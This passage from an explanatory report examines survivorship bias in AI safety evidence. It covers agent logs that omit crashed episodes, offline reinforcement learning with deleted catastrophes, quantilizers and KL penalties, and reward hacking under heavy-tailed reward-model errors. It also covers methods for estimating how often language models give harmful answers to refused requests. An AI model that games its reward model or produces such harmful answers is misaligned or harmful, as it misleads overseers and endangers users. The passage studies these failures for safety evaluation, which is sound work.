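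A critical comment, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, points out that this works only for catastrophes that would also have stopped the planet from forming. Vacuum decay would have done so, but hostile robots looking for planets to colonize probably would not. Thomas thinks there is no need to use the formation date. He counts the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang as time without vacuum decay here, which gives a limit of once every 4.5 billion years. The two limits differ by less than a factor of two.

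The choice of method can matter more when estimating the risk of our own extinction. Thomas discusses a 2019 estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who used the roughly 200,000 years that humans have survived. That record favours an annual extinction risk of one in 100 million over one in 14,000 by about a million to one. But the three worried that this evidence would be much weaker if humans needed most of that time to become able to study their past. If we needed all of it, their correction reduces the ratio to 1 to 1. Thomas replies that our ancestors still had to survive those years, so the original ratio stands.

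None of this provides much reassurance about AI. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude disasters that only become possible with new technology, and Thomas's argument can't make up for the years of experience we lack. Surviving ten years of a new technology would favour an annual extinction risk of 0.1% over one of 1% by only about 1.09 to 1, so someone who was worried beforehand should be almost as worried afterwards.

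### Enrolled at the start or found at the end

The lesson from David's centenarians applies to AI logs whichever side is right about human survival. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that this kind of inference applies to anything subject to uncertain selection, not just observers. *How to Select Observers* (2020) distinguishes between finding yourself in a group and being picked from it, and attributes selection effects mainly to the latter. Developers pick episodes from a log, so they need to know how each episode got into it.

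Suppose a developer reviews ten AI agents that have each run for 100 days. On any day, an agent might make a fatal error that destroys its environment and its records. If the developer launched only these ten, their survival is about 8,500 times as likely under a daily risk of 0.1% as under a daily risk of 1%. If the developer chose these ten because they were still running, their survival is equally likely under either risk.

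A list of launches could even reverse the conclusion. If the developer launched 27 agents and only ten are still running, that fits a daily risk of about 1%. A daily risk of 0.1% would have left about 24 running. The logs of the ten survivors could look perfect whatever the daily risk was. As with Wald's missing aircraft, the developer needs to know how many agents started. It also needs to know why the other 17 are gone, since some may have finished their work or been switched off for unrelated reasons.

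A log that adds an episode only when it finishes is like David's search for centenarians, because both include only the survivors. To track every episode from the start, as with David's young volunteers, a developer has to record each one at launch, store the record where the agent cannot damage it, and keep the episode in the count even if no more data arrives.

Developers who start keeping records late can still use the time that follows. If they first list an agent on day 60 and it is still running on day 100, they have 40 days of evidence. The first 60 days don't count, because the agent had to survive them to get on the list. If the daily risk is constant, the agent's survival favours the 0.1% rate by about 1.4 to 1, compared with 2.5 to 1 if they had followed it from launch.

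## Can offline reinforcement learning teach caution from data without catastrophes?

Offline reinforcement learning can teach a system to avoid actions that are rare or absent in its data. It can't reveal the danger of a common action whose catastrophes are missing from the data, because the learner has plenty of examples of that action and all of them ended well.

### Why a plain learner overrates untried actions

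Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of past episodes, with no new trials. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) argues that most real-life problems are of this kind, because experiments are often unsafe, illegal or costly. A hospital can't give patients random doses of a drug to see what happens, but it has records of the doses that doctors chose.

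However, an offline learner can't correct an overestimate of an action's value by trying the action, and the standard update tends to select for overestimates. To value a state, the learner usually takes the highest estimate among the actions available there. Some of those estimates are too high by chance and others too low, so the highest is likely to be too high.

Suppose 100 actions are all worth 0, and the log contains one try of each, with random noise of about 1 point either way. The highest estimate will be about 2.5. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) points out that actions with few tries cause most of this overestimation. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, so an action with one try has an error about 100 times as large as an action with 10,000. A bad action can therefore have the highest estimate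 just because the log contains so few tries of it.

If an action is missing from the log, a neural network will still output a value for it, based on what it learned about other actions. The data can't correct that value, and the update passes it back to earlier states. Che (2025) explains in *A Tutorial* that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

### Pessimism and its guarantee

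The usual remedy is pessimism, which lowers each estimate according to how little data supports it. The pessimistic update is

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \hat E\big[\hat V(s')\big] - \Gamma(s,a) .$$

Here $\hat r$ is the average recorded reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, the middle term is the average estimated value of the states that followed, and $\Gamma$ is the penalty. When there are few enough states and actions to count, the penalty is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the action appears in the data for that state. Pessimism subtracts this penalty, whereas learners that can run new trials often add a bonus of the same form to encourage exploration.

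Suppose one action averages a reward of 1 over 10,000 tries and another averages 1.4 over 4 tries. Subtracting a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tries, lowers their estimates to 0.99 and 0.9, so the learner chooses the first. The second action may be better, but 4 tries are little evidence of that.

Jin and colleagues proved how well this works. If the penalties are large enough to cover the estimation errors, then the learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

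$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le 2 \sum_{h=1}^{H} E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma(s_h,a_h)\big] ,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. The proof rests on a simple idea. A pessimistic estimate is never above the true value, so the learner can't choose a bad policy because of an inflated estimate. It can only miss a good policy by marking it down too far, and the sum limits how far that can be. If the penalty is 0.01 at each of 100 steps along the best policy's path, the learned policy loses at most 2 points.

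The sum includes only states and actions that the best policy would reach, so gaps elsewhere in the data don't matter. This condition is called single-policy coverage because the data must contain what one good policy would do, not what every policy would do. A realistic aim for a self-driving car that learns from human drivers is therefore to drive about as well as they do. Under the theorem's conditions, the possible loss shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so a hundred times as much data cuts it by a factor of ten.

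More recent surveys have mostly clarified when such guarantees hold. According to Yin and colleagues, a plain learner already achieves the best possible worst-case rate if the data cover every reachable state and action well, so pessimism matters most when coverage is patchy. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes coverage as the limiting factor in offline learning. A standard measure divides how often the new policy would take an action by how often the action appears in the data. If the policy would take an action half the time and it makes up 1% of the data, the ratio is 50. If the action never appears in the data, the ratio is infinite, and reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions. Steier recommends estimating coverage before deployment and not deploying a policy when coverage is poor.

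### Ten deleted catastrophes

An action can have excellent coverage and still be deadly. The risky action from earlier usually earns 2 points but loses 10,000 once in 1,000 episodes. Suppose the system took it 10,000 times and ten of those episodes ended in catastrophe, but all ten are missing from the log. The other 9,990 episodes average 2. The penalty of $1/\sqrt{9{,}990}$ is about 0.01, so the pessimistic estimate is 1.99. The safe action is worth 1, so the risky action ranks higher, although its true value is about −8.

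The penalty of 0.01 at 10,000 tries is small compared with possible losses of 10,000 because the theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1. A developer who knew the true range could scale the penalty up by about 10,000, to about 100. But if the safe action had been tried as often, it would get the same penalty, and the risky action would still come first.

Some methods use a more refined penalty that grows with how much the recorded outcomes vary. With a complete log, this would work well here, because the ten catastrophes would give the risky action a penalty of about 3 as well as lowering its average. Once they are deleted, every recorded outcome is 2, so the average no longer reflects the loss and this part of the penalty falls to zero.

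The example still works if the action is much more dangerous and kills 99 times in 100. After 10,000 tries, the log contains 100 survivors, the penalty is 0.1, and the estimate is 1.9. If the action killed every time, the log would contain no examples of it, and a pessimistic learner would avoid it. So pessimism can protect a system from an action that is always fatal, but not from one that is nearly always fatal and has been tried often enough.

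This doesn't contradict the proof. Jin and colleagues assume that the recorded rewards and next states follow the same probabilities as the real environment. This assumption is mild for a complete log and doesn't restrict how the actions were chosen, but it fails when an action's outcome affects whether the record survives. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) studies a related case, in which an episode's record stops after some action and all later states and rewards are missing.

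A coverage check before deployment would not catch the problem either, because 9,990 examples look like good coverage. The developer could find the ten missing episodes by counting launches, then add them back to the data with a large loss.

### When missing failures make a learner safer

Removing failures from the data sometimes makes a pessimistic learner more careful. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) noticed this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* when they trained offline learners on deliberately wrong rewards. In one task, where a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper has to move forward without falling, they replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. The resulting policies often outperformed the policy that had collected the data, and they kept the robot upright for longer, though no reward encouraged this.

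Li and colleagues think this happens because pessimism gives a learner an incentive to stay where it has data. Episodes in the Hopper data end when the robot falls, so a policy has to keep the robot upright to stay within the data. For the runs with wrong rewards, they removed the recorded final step of each fall, so the remaining path led somewhere the data didn't cover, which a pessimistic learner avoids.

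This requires planning ahead. In another example, an agent has to reach a key on a grid without touching lava, and the recorded episodes end early if the agent touches it. An agent that only imitates the data fails, because an action can be common in the data and still lead to the lava a few steps later. The pessimistic agent reaches the key even with wrong rewards. Similarly, a car that only copies driving data in which a safety driver sometimes takes over could copy the actions that made the takeovers necessary.

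Li and colleagues prove that if the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within the data, then a sufficiently pessimistic learner will, with high probability, visit only safe states. To test this, they removed every step with a safety cost from the data for a standard set of simulated tasks and ran ordinary offline methods on the rest. The results were comparable to those of the best specialised safety method for each task, which had used all the data. Safety costs were generally low, except in tasks where a robot must move in a circle, which were also hard for other methods.

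Pessimism fails with the ten deleted catastrophes because the risky action is bad only by chance. Thousands of episodes continue safely after it, and their records lead to states that the data cover well. Deleting failures helps when it leaves no examples of the dangerous action in the data, as it does on the grid, where stepping into the lava is always bad.

The effect also depends on what else is in the data. With more varied data, the Hopper robot had more ways to stay upright, and policies trained on wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained on the true rewards. In a task where every recorded episode had the same length, wrong rewards mostly produced policies no better than the recorded behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that the data may favour behaviour the user doesn't want, in which case even correct rewards may not help.

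### Learning from recorded costs

Li and colleagues could remove the unsafe steps only because they were labelled in the data. Most safe offline methods need such labels. They treat safety as a separate cost and look for the highest-reward policy whose total cost stays below a limit.

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the costs to identify actions that lead to danger later. Its method scores each recorded action by the largest cost that followed, discounted by 5% per step. If a collision with a cost of 1 comes 13 steps later, the action scores about 0.51, just above the threshold of 0.5, so the method labels it unsafe. The method then trains a model to generate more examples of unsafe and unfamiliar actions. During training, it raises the estimated costs of those actions and lowers their estimated rewards.

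Tao and colleagues compared their method with ten others on nine simulated robot tasks. A cost below 1 counts as safe. These are some of the averages:

| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| FISOR, which also looks for safe regions | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Imitating only the safe episodes | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Imitating all episodes | 0.57 | 4.11 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian, an offline learner with a cost limit | 0.76 | 8.35 |

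The new method earned slightly less reward but had a far lower cost. Imitating only the safe episodes stayed just within the limit on average. In a separate driving test, this imitation approach exceeded the limit when the researchers kept only a quarter of the data.

The robots became safer but less useful when the method looked further ahead. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot earned a reward of 1.21 and a safety cost of 2.66 when the method looked one step ahead. At 14 steps, the reward was 0.83 and the cost 0.07. At 32 steps both were zero, so the robot was perfectly safe but achieved nothing.

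These are good results, but the costs in such benchmarks are events that the robot survives, such as touching a boundary. The log can contain many of them, along with what happened just before each one. Without these events, all the scores would have been zero and the method would have had no unsafe examples to learn from. Each result is also an average over 20 episodes and three random seeds. Even 60 episodes without a failure would only put an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate, so the benchmark provides little evidence about rare catastrophes.

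### Choosing from the top fraction of known behaviour

A developer could instead limit how far a system departs from behaviour that people already tolerate. In *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced such a proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor. Taylor worried about a system that maximises a goal which leaves out something important, such as one that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. She suggested replacing the maximiser with a "quantilizer".

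A quantilizer starts with a base policy, such as one that imitates people. It ranks the base policy's possible actions by estimated value, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks from that fraction at random, in proportion to how often the base policy would choose each action. If $q$ is 0.01, it picks from the top 1%. Any action in the top fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before, and every other action becomes less likely or drops out. So if $P_0$ is the base policy and $P_q$ is the quantilizer,

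$$P_q(a) \le \frac{P_0(a)}{q} \quad \text{for every action } a .$$

Now let $c(a)$ be the expected harm from an action, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a P_q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_a P_0(a)\,c(a) .$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the base policy's. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful and the value estimates are completely wrong, because the estimates affect only how actions are ranked.

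This makes the bound useful when the data contains no catastrophes. Suppose the base policy takes the risky action in 1% of episodes and so causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 episodes. A learner that maximises the faulty estimates takes the risky action every time and causes a catastrophe once in 1,000 episodes. A quantilizer with $q$ at 0.1 takes it a tenth of the time and causes one catastrophe in 10,000 episodes. With $q$ at 0.01, the quantilizer behaves like the maximiser and causes catastrophes 100 times as often as the base policy.

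Survivorship bias also distorts imitation much less than it distorts value estimates. If a share $s$ of episodes survives in the log, a policy that imitates the survivors can take an action at most $1/s$ times as often as the original policy did. When 99.9% of episodes survive, this raises the bound on expected harm by about 0.1%.

However, the bound guarantees little if the base policy is itself harmful. The developer can't estimate that harm from a log without catastrophes, and needs another source, such as police records of crashes by human drivers. The bound can also be very loose. A car that chose each trip from the top 1% of human driving could still have up to 100 times the human death rate. The bound in the formula applies when the quantilizer chooses a complete plan at the start. If it makes a new choice at every step instead, the factors multiply, so picking from the top half at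 each of 20 steps could increase the harm by a factor of about a million.

### Penalties for changing too much

Chatbot training usually takes a softer approach. The penalty that limits changes in a chatbot's behaviour is normally based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different the new policy $P$ is from the base policy $Q$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} .$$

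A small divergence does not limit harm the way a quantilizer does. Suppose the base policy does something once in a billion episodes and the new policy does it once in a hundred. The behaviour is then ten million times as common, but the divergence is only about 0.15. A quantilizer with the same divergence could make any behaviour at most 16% more common.

Whether training would produce such a policy depends on how often the scores contain very large errors, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows. The paper treats a reward model's score as the true value plus an error. The error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If it is, a policy can have as high an average score as you like and diverge as little as you like from the base policy, yet be no better than the base policy by the true measure.

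Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a million answers. A policy that produces them once in a thousand answers raises its average score by at least 1 point, with a divergence of about 0.006. A policy that produces errors above a million once in a million answers also raises the score by at least 1 point, but with a divergence of about 0.00001, so the penalty for a given gain shrinks as the errors get larger.

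With light-tailed errors, a small divergence allows only a small gain in score. If the errors are also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes it as high as you like. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, partly by scoring 30,000 random sequences with each, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that would get an extreme score from one of the models, but the best text they found was too unlikely under the base policy to be worth exploiting. These results are reassuring about those two models, but later ones could differ, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of the true value.

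Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing the states that two policies reach instead of the actions they take. KL divergence has the same weakness when used to compare states. A limit on the score itself would prevent the problem, because no answer could then earn an enormous reward.

Deleted catastrophes cause a less dramatic error. The risky action gets a score of 2, which is wrong but not extreme, so a KL penalty can hold it back. The policy that best balances score against penalty chooses each action in proportion to

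$$P_0(a)\, e^{U(a)/\beta} ,$$

where $U(a)$ is the action's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the base policy takes the risky action 1% of the time, a strength of 1 raises this to 2.7%, and a strength of 0.1 raises it to 99.6%. The developer has to choose between such settings with data in which the risky action has never gone wrong.

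## Can counterfactual evaluation recover the missing outcomes?

Counterfactual evaluation, which uses existing data to estimate how a different policy would have turned out, can correct for outcomes that are rare in the data but can't recover ones that are absent. If catastrophes are missing from a log, a developer can calculate at most a range of possible values without further assumptions. Developers of language models can also generate new answers and estimate how often a harmful one appears, even if that is less than once in 10,000 tries.

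### Reweighting old episodes

Suppose a developer has a log of an old policy's episodes and wants to know how a new policy would perform. If the new policy would take some action five times as often, the developer can count each recorded episode with that action five times. This is importance weighting. For episodes with a single action, the formula is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i , \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i)} ,$$

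where $r_i$ is the reward in episode $i$ and the weight $w_i$ compares how likely each policy is to choose the recorded action $a_i$.

In the earlier example, the safe action is always worth 1, and the risky one earns 2 but loses 10,000 once in 1,000 episodes. The old policy took the risky action 1% of the time, and the new one will take it half the time. Each risky episode therefore gets a weight of 50 and each safe one a weight of about 0.5. A complete log of a million episodes would contain about 10,000 risky ones, including ten catastrophes. The weighted average would be −3.5, which is the new policy's true value, even though nobody has ever run that policy.

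The method is right on average, but its estimate from any one log can be far off. A log of only 10,000 episodes has a 90% chance of containing no catastrophe, in which case the estimate is about 1.5. A single catastrophe would lower it to about −48.

Long episodes make this worse, because the weight of an episode is the product of the weights of all its actions. If the new policy is twice as likely to choose each of ten recorded actions, the episode gets a weight of 1,024. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) shows that in general this limits evaluation to new policies that closely resemble the old one. It also shows how to avoid this limit in environments where the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the rules are the same at every step.

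Another approach is to train a model that predicts the reward of each action, then average its predictions over the actions the new policy would take. The doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches. It starts from the average prediction, $\hat q_{\text{new}}$, and adds the weighted average of the model's errors on the recorded episodes:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \hat q_{\text{new}} + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \big( r_i - \hat q(a_i) \big) .$$

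With enough data, a doubly robust estimate is correct if either the weights or the predictions are right. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) extends the method to tasks with no fixed end. In the example, a poor model might predict 2 for the risky action and 1 for the safe one, for an average of 1.5. Its prediction would be too high by 10,002 on each of the ten catastrophes. With a weight of 50, those errors lower the estimate by 5, to the correct −3.5.

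### Where both methods fail

If the old policy never took an action, there is no recorded episode to reweight, and the formula would divide by zero. The model can still predict the outcome of that action, but *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) points out that trusting the prediction means assuming the model extrapolates correctly, which nobody can check with the existing data. The doubly robust estimator has the same problem, because it uses recorded errors to correct the model's predictions, and there are none for that action.

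Khan and colleagues instead calculate a range for the uncovered part by assuming that the average outcome changes smoothly. If cars at 50 km/h have an average score of 80, and the average can change by at most 2 points per km/h, then the average at 55 km/h is between 70 and 90. In two partly simulated tests, this method gave narrower ranges than methods without the assumption. It is less useful for abrupt catastrophes. A robot one step from a ledge may be fine, but the next step brings a penalty of 10,000. The assumed limit on change has to allow for that drop, which makes the range very wide.

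Removed catastrophes are harder to notice than untried actions because every weight is still finite. If the ten catastrophes are missing from the million-episode log, the importance-weighted estimate rises from −3.5 to 1.5. The doubly robust estimate is also 1.5, because the model's predictions match every recorded reward.

*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* shows when this kind of error occurs. Standard estimates remain unbiased if the recorded information fully explains which outcomes go missing, but they can be biased if the outcome itself affects whether anyone records it. A developer can't tell from the recorded data alone which situation applies. In one of the paper's examples, which uses hospital records for sepsis, the patients who died had more severe organ failure and shorter records. Ignoring this can mislead doctors about how well a treatment works.

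The paper's remedy is a second set of weights. If a bad outcome has a one in ten chance of being recorded, each recorded one counts ten times. Estimating that chance requires a model of how records get lost and extra information, such as a variable that is related to the outcome but doesn't itself affect whether the outcome is recorded. This can work when some bad outcomes are recorded, but not when none are, because the weights only apply to recorded outcomes.

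### Manski's worst-case bounds

A developer can also consider the best and worst values that the missing outcomes could have. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach from 1989 onwards. Let $\delta$ be the share of episodes with missing outcomes and $m$ the average of the recorded ones. If every outcome lies between $L$ and $U$, the true mean satisfies

$$(1-\delta)\,m + \delta L \;\le\; \text{true mean} \;\le\; (1-\delta)\,m + \delta U .$$

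Suppose that 0.1% of the risky episodes are missing, the recorded ones average 2, and outcomes lie between −10,000 and 2. The true average is then between about −8 (0.999 × 2 − 0.001 × 10,000) and 2. It is at the lower limit if all the missing episodes were catastrophes, and at the upper limit if they were all lost to a harmless network fault.

The width of the range is $\delta(U-L)$, which doesn't depend on the number of episodes. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain that a larger sample collected in the same way has the same share of missing outcomes, so it doesn't narrow the range. They also see no sign that current machine-learning systems will handle this problem better than people do. If a thousand catastrophes and a thousand network faults would leave identical logs, no system, however capable, can tell them apart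 from the logs alone, though a very capable one might think of better places to look for the missing episodes.

A wide range can still be enough for a decision. Manski favours the minimax-regret rule, which picks the action whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. The risky action could be about 9 points worse than the safe one, if its true value is −8, while the safe action could be at most 1 point worse than the risky one, if the risky one is worth 2. The rule therefore picks the safe action, and would do so whenever more than about one risky episode in 5,000 is missing.

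Like Wald's method, the bounds require a count of the episodes that began, because $\delta$ is a share of that number. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) likewise assumes that the analyst knows how often outcomes are observed. The developer also has to specify a value for the worst possible outcome. If that value is −1,000,000 instead of −10,000, the lower bound falls from −8 to −998. If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad, there is no lower bound, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out.

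The main objection to these bounds is that they are often too wide to use. Manski (2026) reports in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similar approach for surveys in 1954, but that Cochran later decided the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Manski replies that narrowing the bounds requires an assumption, and that stronger assumptions make the answer less believable. A developer who drops the missing episodes makes the very strong assumption that they were like the others on average.

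Weaker assumptions can still help. If at most one in ten missing episodes was a catastrophe and the rest earned 2, the lower limit rises from −8 to about 1, level with the safe action. Tracing a random sample of the missing episodes to estimate their outcomes would be better than assuming them.

The bounds are much tighter when the possible outcomes are less extreme. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) gives a formula for the bounds when outcomes are on a numbered scale. If 10% of ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 are missing, the range for the average is only 0.4 points wide. Analysts can use the same method for untried actions. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) fills in the lowest and highest possible scores for reviewer assignments that the old policy could never have made and for reviews that never arrived.

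### When a model of the missing cases can help

A model of how cases go missing can narrow the range of possible values for the missing outcomes if the log contains related outcomes and the model's assumptions are right. Suppose a company starts recording each AI agent after it has run for ten minutes, and 1% of the agents still running crash in each minute after that. If the risk is constant, about 10% of all agents crashed before recording began. But if half of all agents crash in their first minute, the log would look the same and the estimate would be much too low.

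Zilberstein and colleagues found a similar limit in transplant data with missing early deaths. If researchers know from a large registry how risk normally changes over time, a model that accounts for the missing patients can recover the true effects of patients' characteristics. If they have to learn the normal pattern from the same incomplete data, different answers can fit the data equally well. Even when only one answer is right, training can produce a wrong one. In tests on four clinical datasets, accounting for the missing cases reduced prediction errors.

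An AI developer could fill the same role as the registry by following a small random sample of agents from launch. If a type of catastrophe has never been recorded, the developer would have to assume the pattern of risk, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on that assumption.

### How often do language models give harmful answers?

A developer can ask a language model the same question thousands of times without harming anyone, as long as nobody acts on the answers. The record of each answer is also complete, unlike the log of a crashed car. So if a test misses a harmful answer, it is usually because the test was too short.

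Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. They asked 313 harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, and did not try to get round the models' safeguards. For each question, they generated one answer by always choosing the most likely next word, then 10,000 answers with the usual randomness. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the share of questions that received at least one harmful answer.

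| Model | One most-likely answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B includes every question that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000, so the model may still answer safely most of the time. A short test would have missed most of these failures and could have ranked the models wrongly. Llama-3.1-8B seemed safer than Qwen2.5-7B until the researchers had generated about 1,000 answers per question.

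Mistakes by the judge could explain some of the increase. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of questions. But the same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of questions for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the 74%.

### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Generating 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also used importance weighting. They took the average difference in a model's internal activity between safe and unsafe examples and added it back while the model wrote, which made harmful answers much more common. They then weighted each answer from this unsafe version by how likely the original model was to write it:

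$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i) .$$

Here $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models write answer $x_i$, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers once in 10,000 tries, and the unsafe model gives the same answers once in five. In 500 tries, the unsafe model would produce about 100 harmful answers, each with a weight of 0.0005. Adding those weights and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of about 0.0001, which is the original model's true rate. In 500 tries, the original model would have only about a 5% chance of producing even one harmful answer.

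This works only if the unsafe model can produce every harmful answer that the original could. It should also stay similar to the original, because large differences make the weights erratic. Angell and colleagues therefore considered mixing the two models' predictions, or letting the unsafe model write only the first part of an answer. They chose the settings using a tenth of the questions.

The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also tested the method on flattery and made-up facts in two of the models, with 20 leading questions for each problem, and it worked there too. The comparison with ordinary sampling is a weaker check for the rarest failures. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the observed rate. The comparison also left out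 questions for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answers.

The wording of a question can matter more than the number of samples. Another model rephrased 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what users will encounter.

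### Forecasting from small tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the risk across many questions from a small test. Some questions are more likely than others to produce a harmful answer, so the researchers measured that probability for each question in the test, even when no harmful answer appeared. They then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in a larger set of questions.

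Their method assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of questions. If the worst question in 100 has a probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$, the exponent has halved, so the forecast for the worst in 10,000 would be $10^{-2}$, or 1%. The rule of three would give only an upper bound from the same test with no failures.

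In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across a wider set of tests, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. This is a good result for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a tenfold error can matter a lot to a release decision.

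Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, because measuring all harmful answers was impractical. Angell and colleagues' method makes that broader measurement practical. They used about 2,300 reworded questions to accurately predict the highest risk among about 5,400 others, but that is a much smaller jump than from 900 to 90,000. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) also suggests combining precise estimates for a few prompts with this kind of forecast.

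Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on at most a 1,000-fold increase in the number of questions, whereas a deployed model may answer billions of questions a day. They also assumed that future questions would resemble those in the test. Attackers change their questions when old ones stop working, and ordinary users find new uses for a model, so the real risk could be much higher than the forecast.

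### Rarer failures and overlooked ones

Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful behaviour to build their unsafe model, and these may be hard to obtain for the rarest failures. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoid needing such examples by retraining a copy of the model towards the failure, using a separate signal that indicates when the copy is getting closer. They estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. In the setting where estimates were easiest to check, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even with training counted. But the two models were small, and the events in that setting concerned which words appeared in a text, not harm.

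Yang and colleagues also describe a danger for every method that samples from an altered model. Suppose a model fails in one way with probability one in a million and in another way with probability ten in a million. If the altered, unsafe version produces the first failure constantly but almost never the second, the estimate will usually be eleven times too low, even though the many harmful samples would make the test look thorough.

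This problem appeared in experiments by Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They studied models trained to write secure code, which failed so rarely that 2,000 attempts typically produced no failures. They reversed and exaggerated the effect of that training until failures were common, measured how quickly the failure rate changed, and extrapolated back to the original model. Each estimate used up to about 1,000 labelled answers, and 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. Importance weighting was more accurate for short pieces of code that could fail in only one way. For longer code with several kinds of failure, it was sometimes far off, and extrapolation avoided the largest errors.

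Developers can also reduce this risk by sampling only from the original model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model partway through its answers and copy those that seem to be heading towards a failure. If they split an unfinished answer into ten copies, each copy gets a tenth of the original's weight, so the final estimate is right on average. The same samples still give an unbiased estimate if the developer later changes the definition of harm, whereas samples from a purpose-built unsafe model might hardly include the new kind of harm.

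The best estimator depends on how bad underestimates are compared with overestimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods for estimating how often random inputs make a small model produce a particular word, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some existing methods often returned zero because they found no input that produced the word. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, a method that tended to overestimate could beat the one that did best under equal penalties. For a possible catastrophe, a developer may reasonably prefer an estimate that errs on the high side.

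### What the judge cannot recognise

All these methods estimate how often a model produces text that meets a given test for harm. If the judge recognises a share $r$ of truly harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, then with unlimited samples the measured rate will be

$$r\,p + f\,(1-p) ,$$

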